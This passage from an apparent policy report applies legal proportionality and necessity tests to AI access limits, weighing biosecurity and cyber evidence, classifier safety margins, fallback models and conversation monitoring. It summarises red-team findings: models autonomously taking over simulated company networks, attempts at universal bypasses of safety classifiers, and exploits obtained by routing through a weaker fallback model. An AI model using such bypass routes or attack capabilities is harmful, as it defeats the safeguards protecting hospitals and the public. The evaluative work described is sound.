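These trials tested novices, but a trained biologist might gain more from the same model because she can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The evidence about experts comes mostly from demonstrations and tests of models working alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. The review also suggests that scientists from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. None of this evidence measures how much more an expert can do with a model than without one.

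Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, it assessed whether the model could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not. But it already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to produce known weapons.

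In a published review of Anthropic's public evidence, outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the higher threshold, but they had reservations about how the company had reached that conclusion. Much of it rested on the judgment of experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that in one automated test of biological design, people had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic had let outsiders examine other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings.

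The reviewers' criticisms matter for the proportionality test because the harm a limit would prevent depends on whether the experts were right. If they missed something, a looser limit would expose the public to a danger that Anthropic believes it has ruled out. If they were right, a limit aimed at new weapons would prevent little for now, but one aimed at known weapons would still have a purpose. Anthropic would do well to distinguish these two aims when it defends its filters.

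### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Cyber capabilities are easier to test because a model can carry out the whole attack itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

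An attacker who succeeds only three times in ten can try again. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and failures had no consequences, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 83%. In a real company, a failed attempt might alert somebody, but the simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside, but that the test could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

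AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, so a year-old estimate of marginal risk is badly out of date.

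AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

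This largely answers the objection that the earlier networks were too easy. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary users would not get the same performance unless they bypassed them. The test is therefore good evidence that these models could do harm that a limit might prevent. AISI measured the chance that an attack succeeds once someone has started it. Estimates of how well the existing safeguards hold, how many attacks people would attempt on real networks if they could, and how much damage each would do have to come from other sources.

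### Calculating the expected harm

The pieces fit into a short formula. Let *p₀* be the annual probability of a harm without the limit, *p₁* the probability with it, and *S* the severity:

expected harm prevented per year = (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *S*

If a pandemic would kill 10 million people, a limit that lowers its annual probability by 1 in 100,000 would prevent 100 expected deaths a year. In nearly every year it would prevent none, and very rarely it would prevent 10 million.

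Nobody can observe a probability of 1 in 100,000 directly, but we can calculate it from assumptions that readers can dispute one by one. This example assumes that someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years, and that without the model each attempt has a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing the pandemic. It also assumes that the model would make success 1.4 times as likely, as in Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task. The model then adds 0.1 × 1/4,000 × 0.4, or 1 in 100,000, to the annual probability of the pandemic. The attempt rate and the 1 in 4,000 chance are invented, and applying a ratio for one laboratory task to a whole attack is a stretch.

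At the top of the trial's range, where the model makes success about 2.6 times as likely, the same calculation gives 400 expected deaths a year. At the bottom, the model would hinder the attacker, so the limit would prevent no deaths. Substitutes and bypasses matter as much. If they leave the limit only 30% effective, as in the earlier example, it would prevent 30 expected deaths instead of 100.

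A tenfold error in the probability, in either direction, gives a range from 10 to 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the severity is also uncertain by a factor of ten each way, the range runs from 1 to 10,000. A limit would pass the suitability step at any of these figures. The uncertainty affects whether the limit is worthwhile only when the burden on legitimate users falls inside the range. A limit with a burden equivalent to half a death a year would be worthwhile even on the lowest estimate, while one with a burden equivalent to 200 deaths a year would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 200. How far to discount an estimate because its evidence is unreliable is a question for the balancing step.

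Frequent harms are easier to judge. A limit could also prevent 100 deaths a year by stopping 200 attacks on hospitals, if an average of one person would die for every two attacks. The expected harm is the same as for the pandemic, but regulators could count the attacks and check within a year or two whether the limit was working. Decades could pass without any sign of whether the pandemic estimate was right.

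A limit can even increase harm, because defenders use the same tools as attackers. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations after Mythos Preview became available to Glasswing participants. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase may come from the money spent on searching, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. But if a limit keeps defenders from finding such flaws while attackers find them with open models, it fails the suitability step because it increases the harm it was meant to reduce.

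### Severe harms with thin evidence

A limit is hard to assess when it targets a harm that would be catastrophic but nobody knows whether that harm could happen. Anthropic places AI-assisted bioweapons among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and admits that its staff disagree about the size of the risk. Evidence of such a harm could hardly ever meet the Pharmacy judgment's standard of proof. Environmental law offers a different approach, the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions.

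Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. By the same reasoning, Anthropic need not wait for a successful attack before it filters questions about enhancing viruses. That is hard to disagree with, but the weak version gives no guidance on how much to filter.

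Strong versions of the precautionary principle require precautions against any possible serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. They often also require whoever wants to go ahead with an activity to prove that it is safe. A developer that followed such a principle would have to withhold a capable biology model until it could prove that nobody could misuse it, which it probably never could.

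Cass Sunstein, a US legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. If a regulator delays a new medicine because it might be unsafe, some patients may die without it. The same argument applies to access limits. Releasing a biology model might help someone cause a pandemic, while withholding it might delay the vaccine that would have stopped one. Because both harms are possible and serious, the strong principle prohibits both releasing the model and limiting access to it. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the dangers and overlook the others. He accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider the cost of acting and the risks it creates.

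The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the trouble comes from applying the principle carelessly. Anyone who uses it should first settle how severe a harm must be, and how much evidence there must be for it, before precaution is required. If the precaution itself threatens a harm that meets the same standard, the principle cannot justify it. Steel calls this requirement consistency. He pairs it with efficiency, which favours the less costly of the precautions that pass, and the two together make up what he calls proportionality.

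His answer works well for access limits, though it requires more of a developer than it may first appear. Suppose the standard is a demonstrated mechanism by which at least a million people could die. If a model's help with a particular virus meets that standard, a filter on questions about enhancing that virus is probably consistent, because it is hard to describe how the filter itself could kill a million people. But a ten-year ban on all AI help with biology could fail the same standard that justified it, because the drugs and vaccines it delayed might well save a million lives over that time, and there is good evidence that AI speeds up such work.

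Steel's approach also explains why the evidence threshold matters so much. If a bare possibility of harm is enough, Sunstein's objection applies again, because almost anything could cause a disaster. It is more useful to distinguish anticipated harms from speculative ones. An anticipated harm has not yet happened, but somebody has demonstrated how it would, while a speculative harm depends on a step that nobody has shown to work.

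By that standard, AI attacks on reasonably secure company networks are anticipated. Models have carried them out in simulations, and the main uncertainty is how many people will try and how much damage they will do. Help for novices with known biological weapons is a mixed case. Trials have demonstrated that AI improves plans and answers, but the only large laboratory trial did not find that it helped novices finish the work. Some of the novices' failures came from errors that newer models no longer make, so this limitation looks more temporary than lasting. It would be reasonable to impose a filter now and repeat the trial with current models.

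The risk that AI would help experts develop new kinds of weapons is closer to speculative, judging by Anthropic's own conclusion about Mythos 5.1. That conclusion rests on the opinions of a handful of people, so it does not justify removing every safeguard, but it weakens the case for a broad limit that would keep thousands of biologists from their ordinary work. A developer that wants such a limit should first pay for more experts to assess the risk and for an independent check. The expense would be very small compared with what the biologists would lose.

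## What counts as a less restrictive alternative

Even a limit that would prevent serious harm fails the necessity step if a milder measure would prevent it equally well. German regulators banned certain sweets made mostly of puffed rice and cocoa powder because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court found the ban unnecessary because a label would protect shoppers equally well and interfere less with the manufacturers' trade.

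To reach such a result, a court names the aim of the measure, lists the alternatives, and compares how well they achieve the aim and what burdens they impose. Here the aim was to prevent mistaken purchases, and a label left manufacturers free to sell. The comparison of effectiveness is doubtful because, as Bilchitz (2014) points out in *Necessity and proportionality*, a ban prevents every mistake, whereas some shoppers don't read labels. The court must have accepted slightly less protection without saying so.

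The outcome of a least-restrictive-means test depends heavily on how narrowly a court states the aim, and on whether an alternative must achieve that aim as fully as the original measure or may fall a little short.

### How narrowly to state the aim

If the regulators had aimed to keep imitation chocolate off the shelves, no label could have achieved that, and the ban would have passed the least-restrictive-means test. An authority can protect almost any measure by defining its aim so narrowly that only that measure can achieve it.

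If the aim is defined very broadly, a less restrictive alternative becomes too easy to find. German law required health warnings on cigarette packets, and the Constitutional Court upheld the requirement. Bilchitz notes that if the aim is public health, a large advertising campaign would probably work better and restrict manufacturers less. A court applying the test strictly would then have to strike down the warnings, which hardly anyone would want.

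Suppose a developer offers a biology model only to universities. If its aim is to keep the model within universities, no less restrictive alternative could achieve it. If its aim is to protect public health, releasing the model to everyone and funding vaccine research could count as an alternative, even though the original danger would remain. The aim suggested earlier, keeping people without virology training from making a pandemic virus, avoids both problems. It lets a reviewer consider whether a company laboratory with trained staff could safely have the model too.

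### Equal effectiveness and zero risk

An aim also includes a level of protection. If a developer insists on zero risk, and an alternative must be equally effective, the most severe limit always passes:

1. A limit fails the necessity step only if an available alternative achieves the aim equally well and burdens people less.
2. The aim is zero risk that anybody will misuse the capability.
3. Anyone with access might misuse it, so every measure that leaves somebody with access leaves some risk.
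4. Only release to nobody brings the risk to zero, so no milder measure achieves the aim equally well.
5. Release to nobody therefore passes the necessity step.

This argument applies regardless of how dangerous the capability is or how many people need it, so it would also justify withholding a spell-checker because somebody might use one to polish a fraudulent email.

One objection to an aim of zero risk is that it is unattainable, because attackers can turn to other models. A developer can avoid this objection by defining its aim as zero misuse of its own model, which it can achieve. But a reviewer should reject that aim, because the harm to a victim is the same whichever model the attacker used.

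The difficulty remains with less extreme aims. In the earlier invented example, excluding a region failed the test because vetting also stopped 80 dangerous attempts and shut out only a fifth as many legitimate users. If exclusion had stopped 81 attempts, it would have passed, even though it would have shut out 8,000 more legitimate users than vetting to stop one more attempt. Real measures are almost never exactly equally effective, so a strict test rarely rejects anything.

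According to Bilchitz, Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, would disqualify any alternative that is less effective or costs the state more, and leave such cases to balancing. His court took that approach when Palestinian villagers challenged the route of Israel's separation barrier. It accepted the military's view that other routes gave less security, so the chosen route passed the necessity step. The route then failed at balancing because another would have spared the villagers a great deal of harm with only slightly less security.

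The villagers won anyway, but which step decides the outcome matters when a company applies the test to itself, because the company also does the balancing. If the necessity step has rejected nothing, little is left to restrain the company.

### Settling for most of the effect

Bilchitz wants courts to count an alternative if it achieves the aim in a "real and substantial manner", a phrase he takes from a 2009 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada. A court would identify the feasible alternatives, keep those that meet this standard, and estimate how each affects people's rights. It would then decide whether the gain for those rights makes up for the lost effectiveness.

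Under this approach, exclusion fails the test even if it stops 81 attempts, because vetting stops about 99% as many with a fifth of the burden. The classifier in the same example stops 60 attempts, 74% as many as exclusion, with 1% of exclusion's burden. Stopping that share might be substantial enough if the attempts are petty frauds, but hardly if each could start a pandemic.

Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, objects to weighing at this stage because he fears that judges will pass off value judgments as a neutral comparison of means. Bilchitz replies that judges can't avoid value judgments here, and that the weighing is more limited than in the final step because it only compares measures with one another. Grimm also gives an example of a law that a court can reject only in that final step, by balancing. The law lets police shoot someone dead when nothing else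 would protect a piece of property, so no milder alternative exists.

Small losses of protection can also add up. If reviewers repeatedly replace a limit with an alternative that keeps 90% of the current protection, less than half of the original protection remains after seven replacements. They can prevent this by always comparing alternatives with the original limit.

Another worry is that somebody can always think of a milder measure. Justice Harry Blackmun of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1979 that a judge who couldn't would be "unimaginative indeed". Bilchitz therefore considers only feasible alternatives, but he doesn't let an authority reject one merely by claiming that it lacks the resources. In *S v Williams* (1995), the South African government argued that it lacked the staff and facilities to replace corporal punishment for young offenders. The Constitutional Court looked at community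 service and supervision, and insisted that the state should find the resources. A developer that says it can't afford a narrower safeguard deserves similar scepticism.

### "Less" or "least" in European law

The European Court of Human Rights has never settled how much the existence of an alternative matters. Christoffersen (2013), in *Human Rights as Balancing Tools*, cites a 1986 judgment in which the court rejected a strict necessity test and treated alternatives as one factor among others. The court's Grand Chamber was much stricter in two 2012 judgments. In one, it held that authorities must establish that no alternative would achieve the same aim with less damage to the right.

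Eva Brems and Laurens Lavrysen studied the court's judgments up to 2013 and found that it used two versions of the test. The substantive version requires authorities to adopt the less restrictive means, while the procedural version only requires them to consider it. *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers* (Lavrysen 2018) reported that the court still hadn't chosen between them.

The court applied the substantive version in a case about a Luxembourg newspaper. An investigating judge had ordered a search of its offices to find out who wrote an article. As Strasbourg Observers (2013) recounts, the official list of journalists already showed someone with a very similar name as an employee of the newspaper. The judge could have checked the list first, so the search was unnecessary.

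Two judgments from May 2018 focused more on procedure. Hungarian police had banned a union protest of 50 to 100 people on the road to Budapest airport, and the court found a violation mainly because the police had not looked for a way to allow it without disrupting traffic. In Turkey, officials had refused to bury people killed by the security forces in the cemetery their parents chose, and then buried the bodies at night without the parents present. The court objected that nobody had considered a short delay or a small family funeral. Judge Lemmens agreed with the result but warned that a duty to adopt the least restrictive means would leave national authorities only one lawful option.

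In *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing*, Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025) ask whether necessity requires "less" or "least" intrusive means. EU data protection law contains both standards, according to *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen on European Law Blog*, a notice from their research group, LSTS. A company that relies on its legitimate interests to process personal data must consider less intrusive means, while the duty to minimise data requires the least intrusive. A developer that stores European users' conversations to search for misuse could face both. The standards are logically almost the same, because a measure is the least intrusive option if no less intrusive one would work, but in practice they differ in how far the company has to search for alternatives.

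The procedural version is easier to apply to access limits, since outsiders seldom know which safeguards a developer could build. But Lavrysen warns that a court would abdicate its responsibility if it accepted a mere formality. A developer should therefore have to show which alternatives it tested and how they performed, not just produce a memo saying it considered them.

### Household filters and age checks in US law

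American judges require a law to use the least restrictive means only under strict scrutiny, which applies to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content. Laws that burden protected speech only incidentally get intermediate scrutiny. They must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but they can survive even if a less restrictive alternative exists. Laws that restrict only unprotected speech get rational-basis review, which is even more lenient.

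*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned a federal law meant to protect children from sexual cable channels. Most cable operators complied by showing the channels only at night, so households in their areas could not watch them for two-thirds of the day. Another provision already let households have channels blocked on request. Few had asked, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that such blocking could be effective with enough publicity. The Court therefore counted it as a less restrictive alternative, even though it had not yet been effective, and the law failed strict scrutiny.

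The U.S. Supreme Court again considered filters as an alternative to a ban in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). Congress had made it a crime to post material harmful to minors on the web for commercial purposes. The justices voted five to four to keep the law on hold because filtering software appeared less burdensome than the age checks of the time and potentially more effective, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* explains. The evidence was more than five years old, so the lower court had to look again at the technology and at newer laws that might offer further alternatives.

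In both cases, the people who wanted protection could use the filter themselves, as parents do when they block a channel at home. A hospital can't install a filter on an attacker's computer. The nearest equivalent for AI is a defence that potential victims control, such as repairing their own software, but it will seldom replace a limit on access altogether.

Texas won a similar dispute at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Its law requires a commercial website to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Six justices applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that adults could still see everything once they had proved their age. The challengers proposed filters on children's devices instead, but the majority said the law would stand even if filters worked equally well or better.

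Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, would have applied strict scrutiny. She thought Texas's law might survive it because filters might be much less effective than age checks. But if an equally effective measure restricted adults less, she saw no reason to excuse Texas from using it. She also took the burden more seriously than the majority did. Visitors have to reveal something about their viewing habits, and websites pay at least $40,000 for every 100,000 checks.

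*Paxton* offers limited support for identity checks on AI users because the majority relied on the fact that the same sexual material can be unprotected speech for children and protected speech for adults. *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that the ruling will have limited impact because no other content has that status. If a state ordered identity checks for questions about virology, a court could still apply strict scrutiny and require the least restrictive means.

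### The intervention ladder

Public health ethics offers a simple way to list alternatives before comparing them. In *Public health: ethical issues* (2007), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranked policies on a ladder by how much they intrude on choice. At the bottom, a government does nothing or only monitors. Above that, it can inform people, enable them to choose differently, change the default, offer incentives, impose disincentives, restrict choice and, at the top, eliminate it. A government needs a stronger justification for each higher rung.

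A developer can warn users, leave a risky capability switched off until they ask for it, suspend accounts after misuse, restrict the capability or withhold it. Considering these options from least to most restrictive makes it harder to overlook a milder one.

The lower rungs, such as warnings and defaults, are less useful here than in public health. Many health policies protect people from their own choices, and a smoker may welcome advice, but an attacker will ignore a warning. Warnings and defaults can still prevent accidents, for instance if a model asks for confirmation before scanning a network the user may not own.

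Griffiths and West argued in *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) that the original ladder leaves out public health measures that increase people's autonomy. Some measures against AI misuse also increase autonomy. For example, paying hospitals to repair their software restricts nobody, and it may protect them from attacks better than another restriction on users would.

### A checklist for an access limit

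The table applies the necessity step to an invented case in which a developer gives only 50 partner organisations access to a model because the model writes exploits.

| Item | What to establish | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Which harm the limit should reduce, and who might cause it | Fewer attacks by people who can't write exploits themselves |
| Available alternatives | What the developer or anyone else could realistically do instead | Release the model to everyone but block exploit-writing |
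| Effect lost | The harm that the limit prevents and the alternative does not | The limit stops 40 attacks a year and the alternative 36, so 4 are lost |
| Burden saved | How many legitimate users would be better off, and by how much | The limit shuts out 30,000 people and the alternative hampers 3,000, so it spares 27,000 |
| Who pays | Whether the cost falls on the developer, users, potential victims or the public | The developer pays $2.7 million a year, or $100 for each person spared |
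| Time needed | How long the alternative takes to build, and what applies until then | Three months |

If the alternative must be equally effective, the limit passes because it stops four more attacks. On Bilchitz's approach, the alternative counts because it keeps nine-tenths of the protection with a tenth of the burden. A reviewer must then decide whether stopping each additional attack justifies burdening 6,750 more people. It might if each attack closed a hospital for a week, but not if each one defaced a website.

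Cost should be assessed separately, since an alternative can look mild only because someone else pays for it. If the developer released the model without any block and expected hospitals to repair their systems faster, its users would benefit while the hospitals paid for the repairs. Here the developer pays, and it can easily afford $2.7 million a year, so the cost doesn't justify rejecting the alternative.

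The alternative isn't available during the three months it takes to build, so the limit passes the test for that period if no other alternative would work. When the developer imposes the limit, it should set a date for replacing it. Otherwise it could keep the limit indefinitely by never starting work on the alternative.

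## Filtering requests instead of excluding people

A filter that blocks only dangerous requests can replace a list of approved partners if it stops most of the harmful use that the list would have stopped. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to Glasswing participants, and in June it released the similarly capable Fable 5 to the public with filters. The figures it has since published on several changes to those filters are probably the best public record of how far filtering can replace exclusion, though most come from Anthropic's own tests.

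### Classifiers and the safety margin

A classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer sets the score above which requests are blocked. Lowering this threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. To block more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones, the developer needs a classifier that distinguishes them better.

Because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, Anthropic deliberately sets its threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless as well (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also protects against bypasses, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only the harmless requests in the margin.

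In a later post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing (attacking a network to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can restrict it to people it trusts |
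| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it, with some mistaken blocks |

Finding flaws appears twice because Anthropic divides it by marginal risk. If many available models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

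Filtering works worst in the high-risk category, where a tester with a client's permission and a criminal without it can send the same request. The filter therefore blocks much of professional testers' daily work, which comes close to excluding them. It blocks far less of what most other programmers do.

Classifiers can miss harmful requests, and people can word requests to mislead them. A bypass can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. Anthropic reports that before the launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal bypass, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses.

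### Fallback to a weaker model

When Fable 5 falls back to an older Opus model, the user sees a notice. For many questions the difference in quality is small, and Anthropic's early data showed fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That figure understates the burden on some users. Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it counts sessions, and one session can be a short chat or an automated job that runs for hours. If every request had a 0.1% chance of triggering a fallback, a chat of five requests would have a 0.5% chance of at least one, while a job of 500 requests would have a 39% chance.

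Fallback also affects work unrelated to the danger. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 55.8% on a set of demanding technical tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributes the gap to its cyber safeguards, but the blogger paddo noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that none of the tasks involved cybersecurity. They covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs.

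According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that a user never wrote can trigger a block. For companies that build their own software on the model, a blocked request simply stops unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic also charges for some biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, so harmless users can be charged for requests it blocks by mistake.

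Fallback is flawed as a safeguard because it sends the most suspicious requests to a less robust model. Anthropic found that its fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. In one of its tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, the fallback model gave the answer in every successful attack. Paddo accepts that attack tests like this should trigger the filter often. Refusing suspicious requests outright would close this gap, but legitimate users would get no answer. A better fallback model improves both safety and the answers legitimate users get, and Anthropic has moved its fallback for biology requests from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5.

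### Monitoring and stored conversations

Monitoring doesn't block requests as they arrive, but it can reveal an attack spread over many requests, none of which looks dangerous alone. The developer can then suspend the account or improve its classifiers. Stored conversations also help the developer find harmless requests it blocked by mistake.

The main weakness of monitoring is that it works after the fact. Suspending an account does not take back an exploit the user has already copied. Monitoring therefore works better against harms that require weeks of help than against those that require a single answer.

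The burden falls mainly on organisations with confidential data, because the 30-day rule changed how Anthropic treats its business customers. Anthropic keeps some data for longer than 30 days, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that storing conversations for safety could also make government scrutiny of them more likely.

Anthropic is preparing a less intrusive method, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced alongside Fable 5.1. Conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, and automated monitoring runs on them there. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without any retention, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This exception weakens the argument that retention is necessary. Anthropic should explain whether it can manage the risk from these customers in some other way or has accepted a temporary gap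 in its monitoring, because customers who don't qualify still have to accept 30-day retention.

### From the June launch to Fable 5.2

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology requests blocked. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that the overblocking became a running joke. After its suspension in June, the model returned with an extra cyber classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often.

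Anthropic then narrowed its filters. Opus 5, released in July, had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it let all users search source code for flaws. It still blocked searching compiled programs for flaws, which Anthropic says is more often a step towards an attack.

On 7 August Anthropic updated the biology classifier after rewriting the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulting experts, and retraining it on new examples. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People could now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still of little use for professional research or drug development.

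Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes Anthropic attributing this partly to users now being able to discover flaws, though not develop exploits for them. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. The company had a commercial reason to reduce false positives. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

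Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit-writing and most biology research. Every 100 biology fallbacks at launch had become 15 by August and, if Fable 5.1 kept that level, about nine by November. The classifiers probably also interfere less with other work. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

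### What the percentages leave out

None of these figures gives the share of harmful requests that the classifiers miss. Anthropic says only that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, and that the August classifier still generally blocks harmful biology and dual-use research.

Without that share, a fall in blocks is hard to interpret, because the published percentages combine several effects. If the classifier has become better at separating harmful from harmless requests, users gain and nobody loses protection, so the old filter fails the necessity step. If Anthropic has only raised the threshold, more harmful requests get through, and the change needs a justification at the balancing step. Anthropic may also have decided to permit a whole activity, as it did with finding flaws in source code. That decision depends on whether the activity adds much marginal risk and has little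 to do with the quality of the classifier.

Anthropic's definition of "false positive" also leaves out some of the burden. This report uses the term for any harmless request that a classifier blocks, but Anthropic uses it only for blocks on content outside the subjects it means to restrict. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question about virology, it has worked as Anthropic intended, so a count of false positives under Anthropic's definition would not include her question. Professional biologists could therefore remain blocked even if that count fell to zero.

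Anthropic has published some evidence about deliberate bypasses. In over 99% of cases, its extra cyber classifier stops the technique that led to the June order. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some combined with 30 publicly known bypasses, and it complied with none. According to Paddo, the firm Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours trying to get working exploits from Fable 5.1 and got none from that model alone but four with help from a weaker model. These results suggest that bypassing the filters takes real effort, but they don't measure how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use.

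Anthropic could estimate the share of harmful requests its classifier misses by testing it on requests that experts have already judged harmful. If the classifier caught all of 1,000 such requests, we could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of similar ones. This would still be an estimate, because real attackers might word their requests differently. But outsiders would learn much more from it than from another figure for the percentage fall in blocked requests.

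### Ten million requests

A hypothetical example shows why the share of harmful requests a classifier misses matters. Of 10 million requests, 1,000 are harmful. With a wide safety margin, the classifier misses 1 of them and blocks 20% of the harmless requests, while with a narrow margin it misses 10 and blocks 3%.

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped |
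|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 999 | 1,999,800 | About 2,000 |
| Narrow | 990 | 299,970 | About 300 |
| Difference | 9 | 1,699,830 | About 189,000 |

Harmful requests are so rare that nearly everything the classifier blocks is harmless, even at the narrow setting. The narrow setting stops 990 harmful requests. The wide setting stops nine more, but it also blocks about 1.7 million more harmless requests, or 189,000 for each additional harmful one. A developer that looks only at the wide setting's average, 2,000 harmless blocks for each harmful request stopped, might accept it without noticing how little it adds to the narrow setting.

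If an alternative must be equally effective, the wide setting passes the necessity step because it stops nine more harmful requests than the narrow one. Under Bilchitz's approach, the narrow setting counts as an alternative because it provides 99% of the wide setting's protection with 15% of its burden.

Whether the last nine are worth stopping depends on what they could lead to. Suppose each block takes one minute of a user's time, because a fallback model gives a decent answer. Then stopping one more harmful request takes about 3,150 hours of people's time. That is far too much to spend preventing a petty fraud, but it is reasonable if the request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which amounts to ten expected deaths. A developer should therefore set a wide margin around the most dangerous work with viruses and a much narrower one around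 scanning a website.

Against persistent attackers, a narrow filter combined with suspensions can protect better than a wide filter alone. If someone sends 100 harmful requests and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the narrow filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With the wide filter, it is about 10%. But if the developer suspends the attacker after three blocked requests, the chance with the narrow filter falls to 3%. Adding suspensions to the wide filter would reduce the chance to 0.3%, but the filter would still block the extra 1.7 million harmless requests.

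If 3% of harmless requests were blocked at random, an automatic rule of this kind would suspend more than half of the legitimate users who sent 100 requests, because they would reach three blocks. Someone would have to read the blocked conversations before suspending anyone, which is a good reason to store at least those conversations. Attackers can also open new accounts, so the real benefit would be smaller than the 3% figure suggests.

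### A crude filter now or a precise one later

Anthropic says waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defended the decision not to wait in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. In his view, users who disliked the fallbacks were comparing Fable 5 with a version that didn't have them.

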